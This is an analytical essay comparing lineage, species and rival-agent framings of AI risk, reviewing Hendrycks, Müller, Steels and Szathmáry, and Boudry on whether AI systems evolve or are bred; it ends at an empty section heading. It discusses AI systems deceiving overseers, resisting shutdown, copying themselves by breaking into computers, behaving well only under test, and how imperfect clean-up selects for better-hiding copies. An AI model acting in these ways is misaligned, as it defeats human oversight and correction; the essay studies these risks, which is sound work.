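# Evolving lineage, new species or rival agent: three ways of describing AI systems compared

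## Three descriptions of AI and the ideas behind them

Writers on AI risk describe advanced AI systems in three main ways: as an evolving lineage, a new species, or rival agents. In the lineage description, AI systems are a second line of replicators, after living things, and natural selection will favour whichever variants get copied most, whether or not they are good for people. In the species description, AI is a new kind of being that will share the planet with humans as a competitor, partner, dependant or successor. In the rival-agent description, an AI system is a decision-maker whose goals may conflict with human goals, and it may be capable enough to win.

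| | Evolving lineage | New species | Rival agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | A design that people or machines copy, with changes, over many generations | A population of similar systems | A single decision-maker |
| Where would danger come from? | Selection for selfish traits, which spread because they aid their bearer's own persistence or copying at a cost to others | Competition for resources and position, or human dependence on the newcomers | Competent pursuit of goals that people do not share |
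| What relation to humans follows? | Breeder and stock while humans control the copying, host and pathogen if they lose control | Coexistence, domestication (in either direction) or replacement | Control, bargaining or conflict |

Many authors mix the three descriptions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), an influential statement of the evolutionary argument, uses the language of all three in two sentences of its abstract: natural selection acts on systems that vary and compete, selfish species tend to beat altruistic ones, and artificial agents may last longer if they pursue their own interests. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that AI systems may soon become "evolvable", meaning that their components, learning rules and conditions of use could undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper is about copying and selection, but the HUN-REN Centre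 for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that took part in the work, announced it under the headline *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

### Each can hold without the others

If a company trained one system, never copied it and never built another, that system could still have a goal that people oppose and plan around their attempts to stop it. This conflict would not require descent, variation or selection. The usual reason for expecting it is that almost any goal gives an agent grounds to stay running and gather resources, which applies to one system as well as to many. Hendrycks thinks a lone, nearly omnipotent AI escaping the laboratory is unlikely, because useful AI systems already exist in large numbers and should keep multiplying. That is a forecast about how AI will develop, so a lone rival remains possible in principle.

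A virus is the reverse case. It varies and passes on its features, and some variants spread faster than others, but it has no goals in the ordinary sense. When biologists call a trait selfish, they don't imply a motive. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow it. Hendrycks also counts web browsers as an evolving line, in which Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out, but hardly anyone would call a browser a species or a rival.

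The species description can also apply where one of the others does not, at least if "species" means a distinct kind of being (biologists define the word in several stricter ways). Cattle are a species but not a rival to humanity. A million exact copies of one AI system might live and work among people as a new kind of being, but selection could not act on them because they would all be the same.

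Evidence for one description may therefore do little to support another. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers, and they grant that this "is not yet a consequence of evolution". They worry that a system that deceives people could gain leverage over them, that this leverage could bring it the means to copy itself with variations, and that an uncontrolled lineage could result. In this scenario, the system is a rival agent first and then starts the lineage.

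### From Butler's letter to von Neumann's machine

These ideas are older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate who had emigrated to farm sheep and had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out. Butler proposed that machines form a kingdom of "mechanical life" beside the animal and vegetable kingdoms, with the lever as its common ancestor. He argued that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals, so watches, for example, might one day drive clocks to extinction. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

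Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. He nevertheless ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. The letter presents the lineage and successor-species descriptions almost in full. The rival agent is nearly absent, because Butler's machines have no ambition, avarice or desire. They reach supremacy because people keep finding it in their own interest to tend and improve them.

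It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant his letter, which looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about self-reproducing machines, notes that commentators still disagree on whether he wanted to support Darwin or criticise him. By 1865 Butler had also tried an opposite view, in which machines are extra limbs of the human body. His novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that destroyed its machines out of fear of their evolution, takes up the objection that no machine reproduces itself. Butler answered that reproduction can be the work of a group. Some plants need bees, most ants leave breeding to a few members of the colony, and machines already help to make nearly all other machines. People drive this process by spending labour and money on making machines "breed better and better".

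Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall, then a young Cambridge fellow, described the evolutionary part more precisely. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself, with slight accidental differences. The machines best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, and he wrote that natural selection would then be "in full operation".

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could build a complete copy of itself, and even something more complicated than itself. Neither man had shown that this was possible. Von Neumann's design has three main parts: a description of the machine, stored on a kind of tape; a constructor, which reads any description and builds what it specifies; and a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it. The constructor builds a new machine from the tape, and the copier makes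 a second tape for the new machine, which can then repeat the process. A chance change to the tape passes to all later generations, so complexity can build up over time.

Von Neumann showed that a machine could, in principle, reproduce and pass on changes to its copies. He designed his machine for an imaginary grid of cells, each of which can be in any of 29 states. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, using a slightly altered grid. It needs about 63 billion steps to make one copy. It would also evolve very poorly because most random changes would break it, so a machine that can reproduce may still be too fragile to evolve.

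### Replicators, lineages and Lewontin's conditions

Von Neumann's tape is what the biologist Richard Dawkins later called a replicator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which is wide enough to include a page in a photocopier. The replicators that matter for evolution are those Dawkins called active, which have some influence on their own chances of being copied. In discussions of AI, a replicator is anything that gets copied and whose nature affects how often this happens. It need not do the copying itself. Genes rely on molecular machinery to copy them, just as the page relies on the photocopier.

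A lineage is a line of descent in which later items inherit features from earlier ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection*, the philosopher David Hull held that lineages are the things that evolve. He used the term "interactor" for anything whose interaction with its environment determines which replicators multiply. If swift deer escape wolves more often than slow ones, the deer are the interactors, the genes for swiftness are the replicators, and the lineage of deer evolves, although no individual deer does.

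Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation). The variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, meaning that they differ in fitness, the expected number of descendants or copies that a variant leaves. Offspring must resemble their parents in fitness (heredity). A population that meets all three conditions will change. The conditions do not refer to genes, and Lewontin pointed out that inheritance could just as well be cultural. They also do not require competition for scarce resources. For example, two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

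Lewontin's simplest example is RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, and those that copied faster took over the mixture. One variant resisted a substance that slows copying. Without the substance, both this variant and ordinary RNA doubled in 1.0 minute, but with it the variant took 2.0 minutes and ordinary RNA 4.1. At those rates, and with ample supplies, the variant would double 30 times in an hour in the treated mixture, and ordinary RNA fewer than 15 times. If the two started in equal amounts, the variant would end up about 40,000 times as common. In the untreated mixture, the proportions would stay the same.

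The RNA had no goals and could not copy itself without the enzyme. The experimenters supplied everything it used, but it still evolved. An AI system's reliance on people and data centres to copy it therefore does not by itself rule out natural selection.

### How AI systems inherit from one another

The closest thing to von Neumann's tape in a present-day AI system is a file of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A computer treats the weights as instructions when it runs the model and as inert data when it copies the file. Unlike the tape, the weights contain no plan of the machinery that runs and copies them.

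Exact copying preserves every number in a model's weights, so it provides heredity but no variation. Dawkins argued that successful replicators are long-lived, prolific and faithfully copied, and weights are copied more faithfully than genes. Each running copy of a model is an instance, and a large service may run thousands at once. The company that holds the weights decides how many instances to run, often through a rule that starts more when customers send more requests. If the developer has published the weights (open weights), anyone who downloads them can decide how many to run.

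Variation comes from other sources, such as fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, for instance on a law firm's documents. This produces a descendant with the same structure, slightly different weights and most of what the parent had learned. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, and so can customers who buy fine-tuning as a service from the holder.

Merging combines the weights of two or more related models. In the simplest method, each number in the child is a weighted average of the numbers in the same position in its parents, w = αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, with α between 0 and 1. This rarely works unless the parents share a common ancestor, because the same position has different functions in unrelated models. Like an animal produced by sexual reproduction, a merged model has more than one parent, but its parents' numbers are blended, while genes are passed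 on whole. Anyone who has all the parents' weights can decide to merge them, which in practice often means people working with open models.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model learns the first model's behaviour without copying its weights, so it can be smaller or have a different structure. Distillation requires access only to the outputs, so a competitor may do it against the wishes of the first model's owner. Later models also inherit some behaviour without anyone deciding that they should, when text written by earlier models ends up on the web and then in their training data.

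In practice, an agent is a model with tools, memory and a task. Much of what distinguishes one agent from another lies outside the model's weights, in the prompt that instructs it and the memory files that hold notes from its earlier work, so two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently. Anyone who copies these texts passes the difference on, including whatever the agent learned on the job, whereas animals' genes do not record what the animals learn. Users and developers do most of this copying, but an agent with permission to write files and start other agents can pass on its own notes. This is where the AI system itself most easily becomes the one that decides what is passed on.

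Finally, AI systems help design their successors. Developers have models write code for training later models, produce examples for them to learn from and grade their answers. A later model may inherit an earlier model's habits and standards even if the two share no weights. People decide whether to build and release the new model, but the earlier model makes many small choices about what goes into it.

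Hendrycks counts all such influence as heredity because, he argues, Darwinian logic needs only some similarity between one version and the next. Even a model trained from scratch would qualify, since developers reuse successful structures and data. Weights, prompts and memory files also easily meet Dawkins's stricter standard, but distillation and the design of successors look more like the spread of ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers have largely given up trying to treat ideas as replicators ("memes"). Some critics doubted that memes are copied faithfully enough or have clear boundaries. Hendrycks's looser standard makes it easy to show that AI systems form lineages, but the finding is less informative because browsers and boats also form lineages by that standard.

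Researchers also disagree about what counts as one AI. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) reviews proposals that it is the instance, the underlying model or the persona (the stable character that a model presents to users). Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want assessors to examine the whole agentic system around a model when judging whether it could evolve. In Hull's terms, the working agent is the interactor, and its weights, prompts and notes are the replicators. A company can therefore retire a model while its prompts, its memory files and the models distilled from it persist.

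The danger may depend most on who decides what gets copied. Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Their critic, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, makes a similar distinction between domestication and blind evolution in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). Fine-tuning inside a company is clearly a breeder scenario. Open weights are harder to classify because each person who copies them exercises control, but nobody controls the whole process.

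## The case that AI systems form an evolving lineage, and the reply that they are bred

### A third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010) proposed in *Temes* that machines were starting to take over both copying and the choice of what to copy. In her account, when human ancestors began to imitate one another, they started a second evolutionary process beside the genetic one, in which skills, words and stories (memes) spread from brain to brain. Memes thus depended on brains that genes had built. In the same way, she thought, people shaped by memes had built computers, and digital information was becoming a third replicator, the "teme", or technological meme. She first proposed this in a 2008 lecture, and her web page *Tremes* uses the later spelling, "treme".

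Almost any digital file is a replicator in the loose sense, so the argument depends heavily on the definition. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2010), Blackmore suggested "information copied, varied and selected by machine", and did not count human beings as machines. A song on a streaming service fails this test because, although servers copy it millions of times, a musician wrote it and listeners decide whether it spreads. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes* describes the same requirement, that digital information counts as a distinct replicator only when it is copied, varied and selected independently of humans.

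Present AI systems meet part of Blackmore's standard. Computers copy weights exactly, and AI systems write some of the changes between versions. Selection is the doubtful part, because people still choose most of the tests, prices and release dates that determine which versions survive. By this standard, a third replicator emerges gradually as people hand over more of these choices.

### Hendrycks's argument, premise by premise

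Hendrycks thinks that human choice offers less protection than it seems to. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish even if many of their makers wanted the opposite.

Lewontin's conditions are the easiest part of the case to establish. Hendrycks expects variation because armies, advertising firms and private users will each adapt a general model to their own needs. Heredity follows because developers reuse earlier models, data and designs. Fitness differs because people copy popular products and drop unpopular ones, as when other apps imitated TikTok's short clips. Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a formula for how the average value of a trait changes over time, which applies to AI systems as well as to animals.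 Web browsers also meet Lewontin's conditions, so meeting them can't be alarming in itself.

The rest of the argument depends on competition. In Hendrycks's scenario, a company first gives its advertising AI detailed briefs and checks the results. After a year without serious mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them and just asks for a new campaign based on past successes. Later it gives the system a bank account, other AI systems to manage, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind those that do. Each decision makes sense for the company making it, even though nobody wants to lose control.

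Hendrycks finds the same pressure in the history of the field. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. About two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and language models have since acquired abilities that their developers discovered only after release. At each stage, developers gave up some ability to understand and predict their systems in return for better performance. This is good evidence that competition can override a safety property, but weaker evidence about selfishness, because a system can be opaque without benefiting at anyone's expense.

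Speed would make the pressure harder to resist. Evolutionary change depends on the number of generations, and Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could pass through millions or even billions of them in one human lifetime. A million generations in eighty years means one every 42 minutes. Prompts and memory files can change at that rate, but training a large model from scratch takes weeks or months, so very fast evolution is more plausible in the parts of an agent that surround the model than in the model's weights.

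The premise about selfishness comes from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then more ready to mate. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon become less common. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one that is easy to switch off and one that has become part of a company's daily operations. The operators are more likely to switch off the first, so the second lasts, whether or not it wants to. A system that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful, since users reward what they can see. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of a law-abiding agent and a few more. It may rarely use the extra options, but it will do better where they give it an advantage.

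Animals also evolve to help one another, usually when the helpers are relatives or can expect a favour in return. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI systems that outdo them at everything. He also expects the process to reinforce itself, because selfish systems persuade their overseers to give them more freedom, and people then have less influence over the next generation.

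Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" broadly. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly, even with no such intent, a standard that would also make a power loom selfish. This makes his conclusion easier to accept and much less frightening, because it may mean only that AI systems spread while some people lose by it. For systems to deceive their operators and resist shutdown, selection would have to favor those particular traits, and that depends on what the people doing the selecting want and what they can see. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition on which selection depends, and he calls his scenario speculative.

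### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, draws the opposite conclusion from the same biology. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), attribute the argument to a piece LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019. According to this argument, humans seek survival and dominance because natural selection shaped their ancestors. AI systems have no such ancestors and never needed a survival instinct, so even a system far more intelligent than people would have no reason to want power. On this view, people who expect it to want power are attributing their own motives to a machine.

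LeCun and Hendrycks therefore agree that natural selection produces drives of this kind, but disagree about whether AI systems undergo it. LeCun's objection is effective against the idea that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but much less so against Hendrycks's argument, because AI systems that competed for users and computing power over many generations would acquire the evolutionary history that LeCun says AI lacks.

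### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't claim that this history has begun, but they argue that it may begin soon, as developers give AI systems more ability to act and to modify themselves. They think breeding could then turn into the ecosystem scenario, in which no human controls the copying.

Once under way, such evolution could be much faster than biological evolution, because AI systems can inherit acquired traits, such as what an earlier agent learned on the job. They might also borrow code from unrelated lines, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes from quite different bacteria. A language model might predict which function it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that supplies it instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.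 *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates three processes that such a system could combine: Darwinian selection among existing variants, "Lamarckian" inheritance of learned improvements, and agents' own decisions about where to search for better designs.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues also expect any attempt to control reproduction, unless it is perfect, to select most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control. Suppose, for example, that a million copies of a self-copying program are at large, and one in a thousand is a variant that hides better. A clean-up operation removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the variant. About 10,000 ordinary copies and 100 of the variant survive, so the variant's share rises from 0.1% to about 1%. If the survivors multiply back to a million before each new clean-up, the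 variant makes up about 9% of the survivors after the second operation and half after the third.

A less strict operation that removed 50% of the ordinary copies and 45% of the variant would hardly change the proportions. Strict control therefore selects more strongly than lax control, but leaves fewer survivors. The example assumes that the survivors can multiply without permission and pass on their ability to hide. Bacteria can do both, which is why antibiotics produce resistant strains.

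None of this requires human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. Müller and colleagues add that AI systems and people use some of the same resources, so a line of efficient self-copiers would eventually divert resources that people need. In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they suggest that the point at which AI can evolve towards greater complexity "may be a more critical milestone" than human-level AI. Von Neumann's self-copying machine was too fragile to reach this point.

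Szathmáry warns that crossing the threshold might bring a new "major transition" in evolution, in which evolvable AI replaces or at least dominates humans. He and John Maynard Smith introduced the term in 1995. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives their main criterion as a shift in how "information is stored and transmitted". In many of their cases, things that used to replicate independently could afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger whole. For example, the cell with a nucleus probably arose when a bacterium began living inside another microbe. Critics objected that the original list of eight transitions mixed different kinds of event, and biologists have since put more weight on the formation of larger wholes.

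Evolvable AI fits the criterion about information quite well, since its lineages would store and pass on what they had learned in a new way, but it fits the other criterion poorly. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* reserves its central category for cases in which a new, higher-level unit of selection emerges. A line of AI systems that pushed people aside would have replaced them, much as one group of animals replaces another, without becoming a unit of that kind. The danger would be the same whichever label biologists preferred.

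### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Under Lewontin's conditions, selection is either taking place or not, whereas Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places each evolving population in a multidimensional space. Textbook cases cluster in one region, and marginal cases, such as slime moulds or competing empires, lie further out.

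One dimension is the accuracy of copying. Too many errors destroy useful features, but without any errors nothing new appears. Cells with nuclei come close to the ideal, with at most about one mutation per ten billion units of DNA in each generation. Another dimension is the smoothness of the "fitness landscape", meaning how much a slight change in design affects success. On a smooth landscape, selection can improve a design through small changes, while on a rugged one most small changes fail.

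It also matters whether individuals succeed because of their own features. Hendrycks's story of the web browsers contains a counterexample, since Internet Explorer survived for years partly because Microsoft stopped users from removing it. Godfrey-Smith also asks whether a population has parts reserved for reproduction, as animals have eggs and sperm. Boudry and Friederich consider two more dimensions, the route of inheritance and the amount of intelligent direction. AI development differs from the textbook case on most of these.

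| Dimension | Textbook Darwinian case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with rare errors | Exact for weights, loose for distillation |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | From light fine-tuning to complete redesign |
| Effect of a small change | Usually small | Often hard to predict |
| Reason for success | The individual's own features | Its own features, but also marketing and the owner's computing power |
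| Parts reserved for reproduction | Eggs and sperm, which do not record what the body learns | No firm barrier, since later systems can inherit what an agent learns |
| Route of inheritance | From one or two parents | From several models at once, sometimes including competitors' |
| Direction | Blind variation and blind selection | People guide most of the changes and most of the selection |

AI systems that evolve in ways far from the textbook case may still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when improvements pass freely between lines, because the family tree becomes a tangle. But bacteria swap genes all the time, as they acknowledge, and this is one reason antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. Inheriting learned traits likewise makes AI less Darwinian and quicker to adapt. Their case for reassurance rests almost entirely on the last row of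 the table.

### Selection with foresight

Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. Suppose a breeder lets only the gentlest dogs have puppies. The dogs vary in gentleness, gentleness runs in families and gentle dogs leave more descendants, so all three conditions hold. People have long killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, and in many breeds this has favoured meekness and obedience, the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts.

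Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems evolve, but he relies on evidence from blind selection in the wild to predict that they will become selfish. Hendrycks remarks in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it determines which traits result.

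They also object to describing a bred trait as selfish, because the description can be correct without explaining anything. In Dawkins's metaphorical sense, the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears, but everyone already knows why people breed spaniels.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are bred. As they put it, GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself. AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors, but developers still decide which ones to release and try to weed out signs of deceit or power-seeking. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as people have bred fighting dogs, and the systems would count as domesticated as long as people controlled their reproduction.

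Boudry and Friederich use the history of other dangerous technologies to answer the worry that competition between companies could produce selfish AI systems that no company wanted. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents are expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, for example, exposed security failures, led to costly settlements and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer despite commercial pressure. They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than a nuclear reactor, and so many more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand less well how it works. But they think neither difference creates any pressure towards selfishness.

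The airline example depends on everyone being able to see a crash and which company's aircraft was involved, and AI failures may not be so visible. Market pressure should work well against faults that customers notice, such as rudeness or wrong answers, but less well against a trait that stays hidden while the system performs well. Selfish traits of the sort Hendrycks describes would often be hidden in this way.

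Boudry and Friederich do accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's warning. If AI systems went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, they would probably evolve a drive to survive and dominate, and would resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich take an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners build their offspring there. A rogue group might set up such a contest deliberately, or one might start by accident.

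Boudry and Friederich are less worried about AI systems that take charge of their own improvement. Such systems would plan their own changes, so selection would not be blind, and a superintelligent AI would be unlikely to leave its future to trial and error. This offers little comfort. Foresight in breeding has protected people from their livestock because people were the breeders. Darwin wrote, in a passage they quote, that "Man selects only for his own good". An AI system that bred its own successors with equal care might select for its own good. Boudry and Friederich would be right to reply that this isn't Darwinian evolution, but people could still lose control.

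### Breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues say they think the domestication argument gives false comfort. Farmers have selected animals and plants for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect the farmers' ability to control them, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. People control animals largely because people are cleverer, so breeding AI systems for intelligence reduces the advantage on which developers' control depends.

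Boudry offers chess engines as a counterexample. Programmers have been making them stronger for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He concludes that greater ability doesn't bring a desire for self-preservation, and that such a desire has to be programmed in or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess engine example shows that some kinds of ability can increase without making a system harder to control. But a chess engine can only choose moves. However strong it becomes, it does not learn how people think, how computer networks work or how its operators test it. Müller and colleagues worry about these broader abilities, which developers do select for because customers will pay for them. A fairer example would compare weaker and stronger versions of a general-purpose agent.

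A harmful trait may also arise in a third way, besides programming and long periods of blind selection. Breeders can change one trait by selecting for another that happens to go with it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up a market that charged AI agents for the length of their output, and within 25 rounds the agents' accuracy had collapsed. No rule rewarded wrong answers, but agents paid less for short output, which in these agents went with poor arithmetic. Boudry and Friederich think that selfish systems are unlikely to gain an advantage as long as the breeders' criteria are unrelated or opposed to those of blind selection. But as the market experiment illustrates, breeders may not know which traits are related. The experiment did not show that intelligence and resistance to control are linked in this way.

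Müller and colleagues add, in their July 2026 reply to Boudry, that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning how they behave, because nobody fully understands how the systems work inside. Tests of behaviour easily miss rare disasters. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 99% chance of finding no catastrophic failures, but a hundred million tasks after release would produce about a hundred.

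Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that all breeders worked this way until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich had already mentioned that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. A poisonous potato is poisonous whether or not anyone is testing it, but an AI system that could recognise a test might behave well during the test and differently afterwards, in which case even a very long trial would reveal little.

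### Many selectors

*Evolvable AI* also objects that the domestication argument assumes a single breeder in charge. With open weights, hobbyists, customers and competitors all do some of the selecting. Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may later select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal for whatever gets past filters.

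Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and most breeds of dog came from the choices of thousands of people, many of whom had no long-term aim, and no central authority planned them. He adds that a wide range of preferences should make it less likely that all AI systems evolve towards one selfish type, since dog breeders with different tastes produced very different dogs. When a platform breeds an AI system to be addictive, he blames the platform, just as he would blame a tobacco company for an addictive cigarette.

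Boudry is right that disagreement among selectors should produce variety, but it may not stop the spread of traits that help a model get copied whoever is choosing. A hobbyist, a company and a criminal may want different things from a model, yet all of them will more readily copy one that is cheap to run, makes a good first impression and is hard to replace. Selection for these shared advantages therefore adds up across users. The first two may be harmless or even welcome. Being hard to replace is close to the trait that Hendrycks fears, and it could spread without anyone having wanted it.

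Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between deliberate breeding and natural selection. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they like best and gradually change the breed without meaning to. House cats show how far such a process can drift from human control. They live with people and depend on them to varying degrees, but most choose their own mates, so biologists often call their domestication incomplete. Open-weights models have not drifted as far from human control, but they too have no breeder for the population as a whole.

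### Deception

Deception matters to both sides because it could hide bad traits from the people selecting AI systems, who then couldn't breed those traits out. Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems already show "deceptive competence" and hidden triggers that survive ordinary safety measures, and that both make it harder to tell which systems are safe.

Boudry doubts that current language models deceive in the relevant sense. They learned from text by people, who often lie, so they produce lies where a lie suits the story. He cites the AI researcher Séb Krier, who observed that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare undying love in a romance. For a Darwinian account to hold, deceptive systems would have to pass the tendency on and outcompete honest ones over many generations. Boudry sees the opposite happening, since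 companies retrain models they catch deceiving people, and newer models score better on tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want).

In their reply of July 2026, Müller and colleagues largely sidestep this objection. They argue that the leverage deception gives AI systems over people is dangerous whether the deception evolved or came from training. Deception could therefore cause uncontrolled evolution even if it came from training.

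Boudry answers that real deception requires a stake. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving predators, but its genes spread because they are fooled. He argues that a language model in use has no such stake, because fooling people doesn't affect whether it is copied in the future. He quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training methods rather than on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

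This seems too strong. Developers test whole models and keep the parameters and methods behind the best results, much as predators test whole moths. Users' approval also influences which models companies keep and what later models learn. A model that flatters its users, or hides a mistake from them, may therefore pass more on to its successors than an honest one. Boudry could fairly call this breeding by people who are easily fooled, but it would still include the feedback he says is missing.

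Better scores on alignment tests are hard to interpret for a similar reason. They could mean that companies are breeding deception out. But if the tests catch only clumsy deception, retraining could also favour the skilful kind, as in the example of the program that hid from clean-up operations. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which hides its selfish motives from its breeders must already have them, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. This reply works against the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. But selection needs only a slight tendency to start from, and Boudry himself says that models have picked up human habits of deceit from their training data.

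### How near is the ecosystem scenario?

Parts of this exchange are about words. When a platform picks the most addictive version of a chatbot, Müller and colleagues see selection for a selfish trait, and Boudry sees a person breeding chatbots for profit. Both describe the same event, and no experiment could prove either wrong. Nor could an experiment settle whether a system without a stake in its own survival can "deceive". Other parts are factual. It should be possible to find out whether more intelligent systems are harder to control, and whether retraining makes models more honest or only better at hiding their dishonesty.

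The remaining dispute is about timing. Boudry's commentary in *PNAS*, *Domesticated, Not Feral* (July 2026), accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but calls his opponents' view of how close it is "overstated". He argues that people have always controlled how AI systems reproduce, and still do in even the most adventurous research. Müller and colleagues had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the tests that decide which versions survive, unlike in Tierra, a sealed digital world where programs competed without such tests.

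Müller and colleagues answer by citing the experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. These results weaken any claim that AI systems can't reproduce without human help, but they don't establish that the systems form an evolving population. For that, the copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherited, and enough of them would have to survive outside human control for selection to act.

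There is also disagreement about how long selection would then take. Boudry writes of thousands or even millions of generations, which is reasonable for blind mutation. Feral systems might need far fewer if they could inherit what their predecessors learned and rewrite their own code. They would also start out with abilities people had given them. Inherited traits could work in people's favour too. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and lick people more often than they bite them, because breeders shaped their ancestors. The reader suggested that AI bred to be docile might likewise keep much of its docility.

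The two sides also argued over a comparison with COVID-19. *Evolvable AI* asks whether the world is approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved under selection in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI systems have no wild history. Müller and colleagues agreed about the virus but replied that he had misread their point, which was that the possible routes to such an outbreak were known in advance and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to foresee which feral AI systems might cause trouble.

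In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his Quillette essay, Boudry thinks it plausible that the ecosystem scenario will at some point become real, with AI systems reproducing in the wild through accident or malice. He thinks they would then be very hard to remove completely, and he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI systems hunt the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

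He mentions one exception to this pattern, the large Ice Age animals that human hunters helped to wipe out, and argues that it doesn't apply because feral AI systems would face domesticated AI systems of comparable ability. That holds only if the domesticated systems keep up and stay loyal. The comparison with parasites is also limited, because a parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, while self-copying AI systems would be in that position only as long as they needed people to make their chips and run their power stations.

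## The case for calling AI a new species

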